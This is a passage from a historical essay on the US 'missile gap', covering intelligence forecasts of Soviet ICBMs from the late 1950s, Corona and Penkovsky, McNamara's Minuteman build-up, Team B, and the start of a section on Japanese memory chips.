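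Symington heard otherwise from Thomas Lanphier, a wartime fighter pilot who had worked for him at the Air Force. Lanphier was now assistant to the president of Convair, which built the Atlas. In August 1958 the two men told Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, that there had been many more tests and that his own staff were hiding them from him. Dulles had an Air Force colonel look into it. The colonel found nothing to support the claim, and his committee suspected that Lanphier's sources were also counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

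Lanphier stood to gain financially if the Soviet programme was believed to be large, but he had spotted a real contradiction. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 test flights before it was ready for use, so a count of six Soviet tests did not fit a forecast of 100 missiles within a year or two. Lanphier and Symington concluded that the test count was too low. Over the following months, the CIA slowly came to the view that the forecast was too high.

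Symington took his complaint to Eisenhower on 29 August. The president answered that Symington's informants could not know everything that senior officials knew, but he did not mention the U-2 or the American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet missile tests. Eisenhower had also asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him more doubtful about the missile gap.

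Soviet missile tests remained infrequent. In November 1958 a panel of engineers and officers advising the CIA expected 20 to 30 more by the following July, but when it met again in August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", which ended the official belief that Moscow was producing missiles as fast as it could.

### The forecasts of 1960

The agencies adopted their next main estimate, NIE 11-8-59, on 9 February 1960. For the first time, they used launchers, the sites from which missiles could be fired, as the main measure of the force. They assumed that one factory was building ICBMs for the low end of their forecast and two for the high end. A once-secret CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, also in Bird and Bird, later compared the forecasts with the real numbers. The table below adds the size of each error in its last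 two columns.

| Date | Agreed forecast | Air Force forecast | Later count | Agreed forecast too high by | Air Force forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | 31 (9 times the count) | 31 (9 times) |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 136–196 (35–50 times) | 181 (46 times) |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 212–312 (7–9 times) | 347 (10 times) |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 259–359 (4–5 times) | 549 (7 times) |

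The overestimate kept growing in absolute terms, but it shrank relative to the actual force because the Soviet Union eventually started building launchers. Linear interpolation between the agencies' forecasts for mid-1960 and mid-1961 gives 91 launchers at around the end of 1960. The Soviet force reached that size in mid-1963, about two and a half years later.

The Air Force accepted the other agencies' estimate of Soviet missile numbers for 1961 but disagreed with their estimates for later years. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, argued that the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to force its will on the United States or destroy it as a world power. His colleagues thought it wanted enough to deter an attack and, if war seemed certain, to strike first. Walsh's dissent, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964* (1960), rests almost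 entirely on his reading of Soviet aims.

By August the agencies could not agree on a forecast. NIE 11-8-60 set out three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency chose one. Dulles chose the one that reached 400 launchers in mid-1963, about 4.4 times the later count. The Air Force chose 700 (about 7.7 times), and the Army and Navy chose 200 (about 2.2 times). For mid-1961, their forecasts were 150, 200 and 50 respectively, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), when the real number was four.

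The estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. It also contained a frank account of how little the agencies knew, reproduced in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. The agencies had no direct evidence of how fast Soviet factories were making ICBMs, and they had not identified any troops in training or any launch site outside the test range.

### Why every agency guessed too high

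Soviet secrecy was the first reason. Foreigners could not enter most of the country, and for most of the 1950s no Western intelligence service had an agent with access to the missile programme. The U-2 photographed the test ranges but only some of the areas where missiles might be deployed, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months because of Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control.

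Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and on another occasion he said its factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In June 1959, CIA analysts reviewing such statements accepted that mass production had begun. According to the Arms Control Association, when Khrushchev's son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" and that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. The bluff worked, but it also gave American politicians a reason to build more missiles.

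The 1957 forecast of 500 missiles came from estimating what the Soviet Union could build rather than what it would. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new defence secretary, told Congress that the estimates now described the probable Soviet programme rather than the possible one. Even with this change, the forecast adopted the next month was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961.

The agencies had almost no evidence of Soviet intentions. In February 1960 they relied partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy SAC's bases and other American targets, and supposed that Soviet planners had made similar calculations. By August they conceded that the results depended too heavily on the assumptions to be a reliable guide.

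Analysts also did not know that Soviet leaders had decided, probably in about 1958, to build very few launchers for their first ICBM, the R-7, and wait for a smaller missile. They saw that R-7 tests continued and took this as a sign that the missile would soon be widely deployed. But the R-7 also launched Soviet spacecraft. The advisory panel of August 1959 had considered whether some of the tests were for space flight, but still did not doubt that the Soviet military would deploy the missile.

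Finding no launchers was as hard to interpret as the empty bomber bases of 1956 had been, because there could be launchers in places nobody had photographed. In early 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range, and classed four others as possible.

Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, used American experience to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would need many factories and up to half a million construction workers. A project that size should have left traces even in a closed country, but he could not find any.

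Air Force intelligence replied that the evidence existed and that the other agencies were missing it. According to Kaplan, SAC's intelligence officers even gave briefings arguing that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army, by contrast, argued in an August 1960 footnote that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

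The Army was right, and the lowest forecast turned out to be the best, but the other agencies had good reasons to distrust it. Everyone in the dispute knew that a small Soviet missile force weakened the Air Force's claim to a larger share of the budget and left more for the Army and Navy. The head of the Navy's intelligence office had also refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

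Budget interests explain well which agencies gave the highest and lowest estimates, but not why all the estimates were too high. The CIA bought no missiles, yet its director's forecast for mid-1961 was 37 times the real number, and even the Army and Navy forecast was 12 times too high. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That seems fair for the shared forecasts of 1957 and 1958, when the R-7 had flown and nobody could see the rest of the Soviet program. It is more generous to the 1960 forecasts, because by then the agencies had gone two years without detecting the tests and launch sites they expected.

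### How satellites and a Soviet colonel settled the question

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. It was the last U-2 flight over the Soviet Union, and the missile gap was the main reason for it. Powers was on his way to photograph suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in the north. Yur'ya was in fact one of the first places where the Soviet Union was building launchers for its next missile.

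The U-2's replacement, Corona, was a secret satellite that photographed the ground and dropped its film back to earth in a capsule. After many failures, its first fully successful mission came three months later, in August 1960, and produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The images were less sharp, but each mission covered far more ground. The first mission's pictures showed no launch sites, and the next successful mission, in December, covered Plesetsk.

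That October, Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed unusual flights into the test range at Tyuratam, followed by three months without launches. Over the next year they worked out that a missile had exploded on the pad, killing Nedelin and many others. It was a new model that the Americans called the SS-7, the smaller missile Soviet leaders had been waiting for.

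The CIA also gained a well-placed source in Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. He approached the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force was practically non-existent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because a one-party state could direct its whole economy to building them. Penkovsky eventually supplied about 5,000 pages of Russian documents. A single defector might have been wrong or planted, and Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone would not have settled the question, but it made analysts readier to trust the satellite searches that were failing to find the missiles.

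The forecasts for mid-1963 fell quickly once this evidence came in.

| Date of estimate | Agreed forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | No separate figure |
| August 1960 | None (CIA director: 400) | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | Accepted the agreed forecast |
| Later count | 91 | 91 | 91 |

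For the estimate of 21 September 1961, NIE 11-8/1-61, the agencies used a different method from the earlier ones. Corona had shown three launch complexes under construction and possibly a fourth, and the most advanced had eight launchers. The analysts assumed that eight was typical. They also knew roughly how long a complex took to build, and that time limited how many could be ready by mid-1963.

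For the low forecast, the analysts assumed that six complexes were under way and that two more would be started by the end of the year. Those eight complexes would have 64 launchers, which, added to about 10 already in service, made 74. For the high forecast, they assumed twelve complexes with 96 launchers, plus about 25 in service, for a total of 121. These totals were rounded to the 75 and 125 in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). Later photographs could confirm or correct each step of this calculation, but not an estimate of how badly Khrushchev wanted missiles.

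The September estimate was less accurate about the present. It put the number of Soviet launchers ready to fire at 10 to 25, but a later count found that there had been four that summer. The agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas most likely to contain launch sites, and they allowed for sites they might have missed.

The Air Force dissented again. It believed that the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963, nearly three times the real number. It reasonably pointed out that the R-7 had been fit for use for over 18 months and that the Soviet Union was still firing it. But it also argued that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a large missile force, which comes close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann lists as a sign of threat inflation. Still, the Air Force had cut its forecast by almost two-thirds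 in thirteen months.

US intelligence agencies were looking for missiles that could reach the United States, and they underestimated how many could reach its allies. In August 1960 they expected the Soviet force of medium-range launchers to level off at 250 in 1961. Satellite pictures showed sites from the Baltic to Ukraine, within range of most of Western Europe, and in September 1961 the agencies raised their forecast to between 350 and 450 medium- and intermediate-range launchers.

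### An opposition campaign with some Republican help

Voters heard about the gap from senators, generals and newspaper columnists, and few saw any of these estimates. Kennedy, then a senator from Massachusetts preparing for re-election, used the phrase "missile gap" in August 1958. Joseph Alsop, a widely syndicated columnist, wrote in October 1959 that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, when the United States would have 130. In February 1960 the Air Force, the most pessimistic of the services, forecast 800 Soviet missiles for 1963, just over half of Alsop's figure. General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, said publicly that Soviet missiles could destroy the American forces meant to strike back.

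Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported that the administration's public answer was "a plain, firm no". One official said the United States had enough nuclear bombers to "destroy everything", so the number of missiles did not determine which side was stronger.

Wohlstetter (1959) gave a serious reply to this argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He wrote that bombers destroyed on the ground could not deter anyone, so deterrence depended on the force that would survive a surprise attack. He tried to keep this point separate from comparisons of missile totals, but his argument also relied on the size of the Soviet force, since only a fairly large one could hit all of SAC's bases at once.

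According to Kaplan, RAND's strategists tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviet Union had only 150 or 250 ICBMs, which they thought was cautious. From 1959 they got their intelligence from the Air Force and did not know that other services expected far fewer Soviet missiles. By the Army and Navy's forecast, the Soviet Union could not seriously threaten the Strategic Air Command until mid-1963, when the United States would have missiles in submarines and underground silos.

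Lyndon Johnson took up the dispute in the Senate on 29 January 1960, chairing a joint hearing of two committees with Dulles as the main witness. He wanted to know why the official forecast had fallen. A year earlier Neil McElroy, then defence secretary, had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Now his successor was denying that there was a gap. It looked as if the administration had changed its method to get a more convenient answer. Dulles said that more evidence had come in, but this did not satisfy the senators.

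Dulles was angry at how the hearing had gone and ordered a new effort to settle the matter. Until then, the CIA had the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts trying to locate the missiles. By April a special task force had about 30, and it later produced the first report based on Corona pictures. Pressure from the senators had helped the CIA find out that their claims about the missiles were wrong.

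The politicians who warned most loudly of a missile gap were Democrats, and three of them, Kennedy, Johnson and Symington, wanted their party's presidential nomination in 1960. They criticized Eisenhower, a Republican president whom voters otherwise trusted on military matters. No bill won support from both parties as the National Defense Education Act had.

Some Republicans shared the alarm. Two members of the Gaither panel's advisory group, Robert Lovett and John McCloy, were Republicans who had held high posts under Democratic presidents. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, demanded about $3 billion more for defence in June 1960. He had hoped to be president, and attacking the defence budget was one way to distinguish himself from Vice-President Richard Nixon. In July Nixon, who needed Rockefeller's support before the party convention, agreed to a joint statement that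 there must be "no price ceiling on America's security".

Some people in both parties wanted to spend more on defense, but they were competing for the same office and did not work together. The missile gap was mainly an opposition campaign. Its most important outside allies were Air Force officers and sympathetic journalists, and some of its best material came from Eisenhower's own officials. McElroy's three-to-one remark, for example, was more useful to the Democrats than anything Rockefeller said.

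### What Kennedy had been told

Kennedy kept warning about Soviet missiles until the election. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. Critics have often accused him of saying this after the CIA had told him it was untrue.

Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Kennedy learned about the intelligence before he became president. The main evidence is a letter that Dulles sent to Eisenhower in August 1960. Dulles had visited Kennedy's home on 23 July and briefed him for a little over two hours, and he did the same for Johnson five days later. The subjects included Soviet missiles and bombers. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department, and Kennedy said he hoped to see Gates.

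The letter proves that Kennedy received a briefing on Soviet missiles, but it lists topics without figures. Day writes that CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union had no more than a dozen ICBMs, while the Air Force claimed hundreds. A dozen is roughly what the CIA believed was already in place, but Kennedy was talking about the next few years, for which the CIA also expected hundreds. The estimate in force on 23 July forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. Nine days later, Dulles put his name to a forecast of 400 for mid-1963.

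If Dulles gave Kennedy his honest opinion, he could have said that the danger was smaller and less certain than Alsop's columns suggested, but not that it was imaginary. The CIA forecast about 150 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the American schedule that Symington had cited in 1958 had 65 by that year. Together, those figures implied a coming gap. Only the Army and Navy's forecast of 50 Soviet missiles left the United States ahead. The first Corona film came back the month after they spoke, and the drastic revision of the Soviet forecast took another year.

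The administration also arranged briefings by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and SAC. These probably did not clarify matters much, since SAC's intelligence officers had the highest estimates of Soviet missile strength.

Kennedy still deserves some blame. He had heard lower figures from Eisenhower's officials but preferred the Air Force's. He presented a disputed forecast as certain and, as Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association points out, implied that a new president could quickly close the gap. Johnson and Symington have less of an excuse. At the January hearing, Dulles told Johnson's committees that the Air Force expected considerably more Soviet missiles than the other agencies did, although Kaplan writes that nobody in the Senate knew how widely the agencies disagreed.

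Kennedy's reaction after he won suggests that he had believed at least part of what he said in the campaign. During the transition Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who had served on the Gaither panel, told him that the gap was a fiction. Kennedy reportedly answered with a single expletive, more angry than relieved. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, went through the satellite pictures in his first weeks in office and told reporters in February 1961 that if there was a gap, it favoured the United States. By that autumn the United States had 57 ICBMs. Alsop, who had done as much as anyone to spread the alarm, reported the new Soviet figure as "well under 50" four days after the agencies adopted it.

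In the spring of 1963 Kennedy asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of the missile gap. He may have been puzzled about where the idea had come from. He may also have wanted a written record that the first high estimates of Soviet missile strength had come from Eisenhower's government.

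## American build-up and later errors about Soviet forces, 1961–1983

By the end of September 1961, American officials knew that the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. The Kennedy administration still built 1,000 silo-based Minuteman missiles and 656 submarine-launched Polaris missiles. American analysts then underestimated Soviet missile forces for most of the 1960s and overestimated them again from the late 1970s.

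### A thousand Minuteman missiles

Ten days after taking office, Kennedy ordered the Navy to speed up Polaris. On 28 March 1961 he announced a second increase, to 29 submarines with 464 missiles, according to Shapley's *Promise and Power*, a biography of Robert McNamara. The intelligence agencies still expected a large Soviet force within two years, so these early orders were a reasonable precaution.

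The larger decision is harder to defend as a precaution. McNamara's plan for American forces, *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (National Security Archive, 1961), is dated 23 September, two days after the intelligence agencies cut their forecast. In it, he still credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50 launchers ready to fire, at least double the agencies' new figure.

The force that McNamara proposed in his *Draft Memorandum* to Kennedy was the same size as the one in place six years later.

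| | Mid-1961 | McNamara's plan for mid-1967 | Air Force and Navy requests for mid-1967 | In place in September 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman | 0 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| Polaris | 80 | 656 | 720 | 656 |

Some of these missiles replaced aircraft, since the plan cut the bomber force from 1,720 to 710.

McNamara wanted a force that could survive a Soviet attack, strike back at Soviet bases and still hold enough in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. He rejected a much smaller force that could only destroy cities. He argued that if war began by accident, the United States would want to destroy Soviet weapons before they were fired, and that a small force would do less to protect American allies. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because it probably wouldn't work and Soviet leaders would find it intolerable, "thus risking the provocation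 of an arms race".

The larger force that the services wanted would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than the smaller one. McNamara calculated that, under middling assumptions, either force would be able to destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities in 1967. The larger force would destroy 25 per cent of hardened missile sites, compared with 7 per cent for the smaller one. He concluded that the extra money bought very little, which was true for cities but less so for military targets.

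General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, told him in a memorandum of 13 November that the services thought the missile programme too small and several White House staff thought it too big. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, had warned in a memorandum of 18 September that a decision on more Minutemen could not wait beyond the next budget.

No one pressed the case for a smaller force very hard. According to a memorandum from Major Smith to McGeorge Bundy, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, seemed to believe that 950 Minutemen could do almost the same job as the 1,200 then planned, but he did not ask for a cut. Calculations published by the State Department's Office of the Historian support his view. In a retaliatory strike in 1969, American forces other than the Minutemen could be expected to destroy 57 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. Adding 950 Minutemen raised this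 to 82 per cent, and 1,200 raised it to 88.

Shapley writes that Air Force generals then used McNamara's own strategy to request more Minutemen and a new bomber, just as he was deciding that the build-up had to stop. They argued that if the United States meant to destroy Soviet weapons, each new Soviet missile was another target. By November 1965, the Pentagon was planning to hold Minuteman at 1,000, according to *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965).

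### McNamara's explanation of the surplus

In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967, McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons. Delivering 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, but many would not have survived a Soviet attack or reached their targets. Under the middling assumptions of his 1961 plan, 36 per cent of alert weapons would get through, or about 800 of the 2,200, twice the number needed for that level of destruction. Under the pessimistic assumptions, only 15 per cent would get through, or about 335, slightly too few.

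McNamara described the surplus as insurance against a Soviet build-up. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few ICBMs but could have built many, and he had no proof that it wouldn't. He said the United States would not have needed such a large force if it had had better information.

McNamara's 1961 plan makes this less convincing. He expected the United States to have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964, which matched the Air Force's forecast for the Soviet Union. The main forecast of Soviet ICBMs was 200 to 400, and the Soviet Union had about 200. McNamara was expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, and he told Kennedy that he would learn of a larger Soviet programme in time to respond. That capacity was already insurance, so he could have waited before ordering so many missiles.

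### Whether American superiority provoked the Soviet Union

In December 1960 Air Force intelligence warned of a critical 24 months in which the Soviet Union might feel strong enough to make the United States choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came within that period, in October 1962, but Garthoff argues that it grew out of Soviet weakness. In mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers, while the United States planned to have 126 ICBMs and 96 Polaris missiles. But the Soviet Union also had hundreds of medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba.

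Khrushchev said that he was protecting Cuba from an American invasion. The United States had sponsored a failed landing there in April 1961, so he had grounds to expect another. Soviet troops alone would also have made an invasion riskier, but they would not have eased the Soviet shortage of ICBMs. His decision to send missiles suggests that the missile balance mattered to him too. But Kennedy's build-up can have been only part of the cause, because no Minuteman was due by mid-1962 and the missiles already in service came from programmes begun under Eisenhower.

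The Soviet build-up of the later 1960s is fairly consistent with a reaction to the American one. By Garthoff's count, the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 between 1968 and 1972. We would expect a delay because missile sites take years to build. Garthoff also thinks that Soviet leaders wanted forces comparable to America's as a sign of political equality.

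But before Kennedy took office, Soviet leaders were already waiting for a smaller missile that they could deploy in quantity. By 1975 they had 1,601 ICBMs, well above the American total, which had stayed at 1,054 since 1967. American superiority probably helps explain why Soviet leaders wanted equality, but it explains less well why they kept adding ICBMs after reaching it. No one can say how many they would have built if the American force had been smaller.

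### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

By the early 1970s many critics of the arms race treated the missile gap as typical. They held that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and built more weapons in response, which drove the Soviet Union to build more. One of them was Jerome Wiesner, the scientist who had told Kennedy the gap was a fiction. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter checked whether the overestimates had continued.

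In the defence secretary's annual policy statements from 1962 to 1972, he found 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that could be checked by mid-1972. He left out short-term forecasts that mainly covered launchers already under construction. The secretaries had used the forecasts to justify their programmes, and they said their highest figures exceeded the highest intelligence estimates, so his sample should, if anything, have leaned towards overestimates.

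| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Cases where even the high figure was not too low | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average middle figure, as a share of the later count | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% |
| Average predicted increase, as a share of the real increase | 33% | 47% | – | – |

The low figure was never too high, and the middle figure was too high only twice in 51 cases.

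The last row matters most, because missiles that already exist make a forecast of the total look more accurate. If a rival has 600 missiles, an analyst predicts 800 and the real number is 1,200, the analyst has predicted two-thirds of the total but only a third of the increase. These numbers are invented, but they give the same shares as Wohlstetter's averages for ICBMs.

Garthoff found the same pattern in the intelligence estimates. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, but they had 1,371. Even the Air Force expected only 600 to 900. In 1966 the agencies forecast 800 to 1,200 for mid-1976, and the actual number was 1,601.

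Wohlstetter thought that public embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials to the opposite extreme, underestimating Soviet forces. They also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities, a goal many Americans thought sensible. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as the American one. When Soviet construction paused, perhaps because of the winter or the arrival of a new model, officials and outside advisers often concluded that the programme was levelling off.

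The figures disprove the claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, but the critics' case does not depend entirely on that claim. Wohlstetter's first forecast dates from February 1962, after McNamara had settled the size of the American force, so the sample excludes the overestimate that influenced that decision. The 51 forecasts are also not fully independent, because officials repeated the same assumptions from year to year.

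The intelligence agencies also made errors that a count of launchers and bombers leaves out. In the late 1960s they thought the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down incoming missiles. A treaty later limited it to 100. The agencies also expected Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads to appear years before 1975, when they did. American missiles had carried such warheads since 1970, so the Soviet Union was falling behind in warheads while moving ahead in offensive missile launchers.

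### Team B

The low forecasts made it easier to argue that the CIA was complacent. In the mid-1970s several members of the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, asked for a competing estimate of Soviet strategy. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel that became known as Team B. It first met on 18 August, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Its task was to see whether the evidence could support a more threatening view of Soviet aims, and officials chose its members "by design" from people who already held that view, as the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* explains.

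Pipes's panel, Team B, accused the intelligence agencies of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the panel with exposing that habit. The criticism was fair for the 1960s, when analysts used American reasoning to set a Soviet "requirement" for missiles. Garthoff, who is otherwise scathing about Team B, blames mirror-imaging for the low forecasts of Soviet missiles aimed at Europe.

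Team B's own forecasts were mostly wrong, as Garthoff's comparison with later evidence shows.

| Team B's claim in 1976 | What was later found |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, with a longer range than the CIA believed | It had 235, and their range was shorter than Team B claimed |
| The mobile SS-16 ICBM might become a large force, and SS-20 medium-range missiles might be converted into ICBMs | No SS-16s were deployed and no SS-20s were converted |
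| The Soviet Union would deploy a mobile defence against missiles | It did not |
| Civilian needs would not hold back Soviet strategic forces | Growth in military spending had just slowed to about 2 per cent a year, and weapons purchases were almost flat |
| Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority within ten years to challenge the West directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking large arms cuts |

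The errors all made the Soviet Union look more dangerous, even though they covered largely unrelated questions. Kaufmann considers this pattern a sign of threat inflation. Team B also treated missing evidence as ominous, as when intelligence found no Soviet programme to detect submarines by means other than sound.

The CIA made some of the same mistakes. Until 1982 it believed that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year, and officials in both the Carter and Reagan administrations cited a "spending gap". The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the Team B exercise in 1978. It found that the team represented only one part of the range of opinion and had spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, but that the official estimates still needed improvement.

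Team B's defenders put more weight on what it wrote about Soviet doctrine. Wikipedia's article *Team B* quotes one defender as saying that Russian sources proved the team "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". Soviet officers did plan to fight a nuclear war if one came, but the CIA's 1976 estimate also described Soviet efforts to be in a better position than the United States if war occurred. The dispute was about whether Soviet leaders expected to succeed. By 1980 the Politburo's discussions were full of worry about the country's relative power, according to research that Trachtenberg cites in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*.

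Details of Team B's report soon leaked to the press, and the Committee on the Present Danger, founded in 1976, took up its argument. The committee campaigned for higher defence spending and against the arms-control policy of the time, attacking first a Republican administration and then a Democratic one. Unlike the missile-gap campaign, it was a cross-party coalition. Paul Nitze, who had advised Team B, and Eugene Rostow were Democrats who had served under Lyndon Johnson. Republican members included Ronald Reagan, who joined the board before he became president, and William Casey, who became his CIA director in 1981.

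### The window of vulnerability

The coalition's most effective warning concerned the Minuteman silos. A silo can survive a nuclear explosion unless the warhead lands close by, so accuracy matters more than explosive power. By the usual formula, halving a warhead's miss distance has the same effect on a silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Once a single Soviet missile could carry several accurate warheads, it could threaten several American missiles.

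People who feared a "window of vulnerability" imagined the Soviet Union destroying most American ICBMs in a surprise attack while keeping many of its own. The president would still have submarines and bombers, but submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, and bombers would take hours to arrive. If he attacked Soviet cities instead, the Soviet Union could destroy American ones. Soviet leaders who understood this might take greater risks in a crisis.

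The intelligence agencies kept changing their predicted date for the danger. In 1974 they expected it between 1981 and 1985. After Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than expected, they moved the date up to 1980–81. Reagan responded in October 1981 by deciding to build the large MX missile and the B-1 bomber, Time reported in *Closing a Window, Slowly*. But by early 1984 analysts had concluded that they had overestimated Soviet accuracy, and the next estimate moved the date back to the early 1990s.

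The window argument also left out most of the American force. By Garthoff's count, the United States had about 9,200 long-range nuclear warheads and bombs in 1980, compared with the Soviet Union's 6,000. Many of the American weapons were on submarines that the Soviet Union could not find.

Reagan still had to decide where to put the MX, since a new missile in an old silo would be as vulnerable as the one it replaced. In January 1983 he gave the problem to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general. Its advisers included former defence secretaries from both parties. The commission (1983) reported in April, before analysts had corrected their figures for the accuracy of Soviet missiles. It accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos then in use.

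But the commission argued against judging the silos in isolation, because a Soviet attacker would also have to hit the bombers. If the Soviets launched their submarine missiles and ICBMs at the same time, the submarine missiles would hit bomber bases more than 15 minutes before the ICBMs reached the silos, and the United States could launch its own ICBMs in between. If the Soviets delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, the bombers would have time to take off.

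The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. It also proposed a small single-warhead missile for the 1990s, so that an attacker could not destroy several warheads with one. The first recommendation seemed odd because the country had wanted the MX partly because those silos were vulnerable. The commission gave other reasons, including the need to threaten hardened Soviet targets and to show resolve in arms talks. According to an account from Harvard's Belfer Center, the commission mainly sought a political compromise over the MX. Reagan endorsed the report on 19 April, according to the State Department.

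### Correcting an estimate

US intelligence agencies often made a new error when correcting an old one. In 1960 their analysts predicted too many Soviet ICBMs, and from 1963 they predicted too few. Those low forecasts later gave Team B grounds to criticize the agencies. The agencies underestimated Soviet missile accuracy in the early 1970s and overestimated it from 1977. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even their lowest forecast of Soviet warheads was too high.

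A warning can be right even if an earlier one was a false alarm. The Air Force's forecast of 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs was too low by at least 470, though in 1964 it would have been natural to dismiss it because of the Air Force's record in the missile gap. It was also a mistake to trust Team B in 1976, though this was just as natural because the CIA had been too optimistic.

The agencies were much more accurate when they could count launchers under construction. Wohlstetter found that their estimates of these launchers were on average 3 per cent too low for ICBMs and 2 per cent too high for submarine missiles. Most of the error came from guessing what Soviet leaders would start building next. An agency's past mistakes were a poor guide to the accuracy of its next forecast, and the share of the forecast launchers already under construction was a more useful one.

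## The alarm over Japanese chips and computers, 1980–1987

Japanese memory chips were much easier to count than Soviet missiles, because American companies bought them and could test them. By 1986 Japanese firms held about three-quarters of the world market for DRAMs, and most American firms had stopped making them. Warnings about memory chips were therefore accurate. Many of the same people also forecast, on much less evidence, that Japan would take over the computer industry and that American forces would come to depend on Japanese technology.

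### What happened in memory chips

DRAMs came in generations, each storing four times as much data as the last. The 16K chip, which held about 16,000 bits, appeared in 1976, the 64K chip in 1979 and the 256K chip in 1982. Chips of the same generation were almost interchangeable, so customers chose between them on price and reliability. A firm that was late with a new generation could lose its sales within months.

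Japanese firms took a larger share of the market with each generation of chips. According to Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, they had 40 per cent of the market for 16K chips by 1979, 70 per cent for 64K chips by the end of 1981, and more than 80 per cent for 256K chips from 1982 to 1986. Their share of all semiconductors rose more slowly. The first row of the table below comes from Irwin and the others from the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon.

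| World market | 1970s | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAMs | US 70%, Japan under 30% (1978) | – | US 20%, Japan 75% |
| All chips sold to other firms | US nearly 60%, Japan 20% (1975) | US under 50%, Japan 40% | US under 45%, Japan just over 45% |
| All chips, including those that firms made for themselves | US 67%, Japan 25% (1975) | – | US 50%, Japan 39% |

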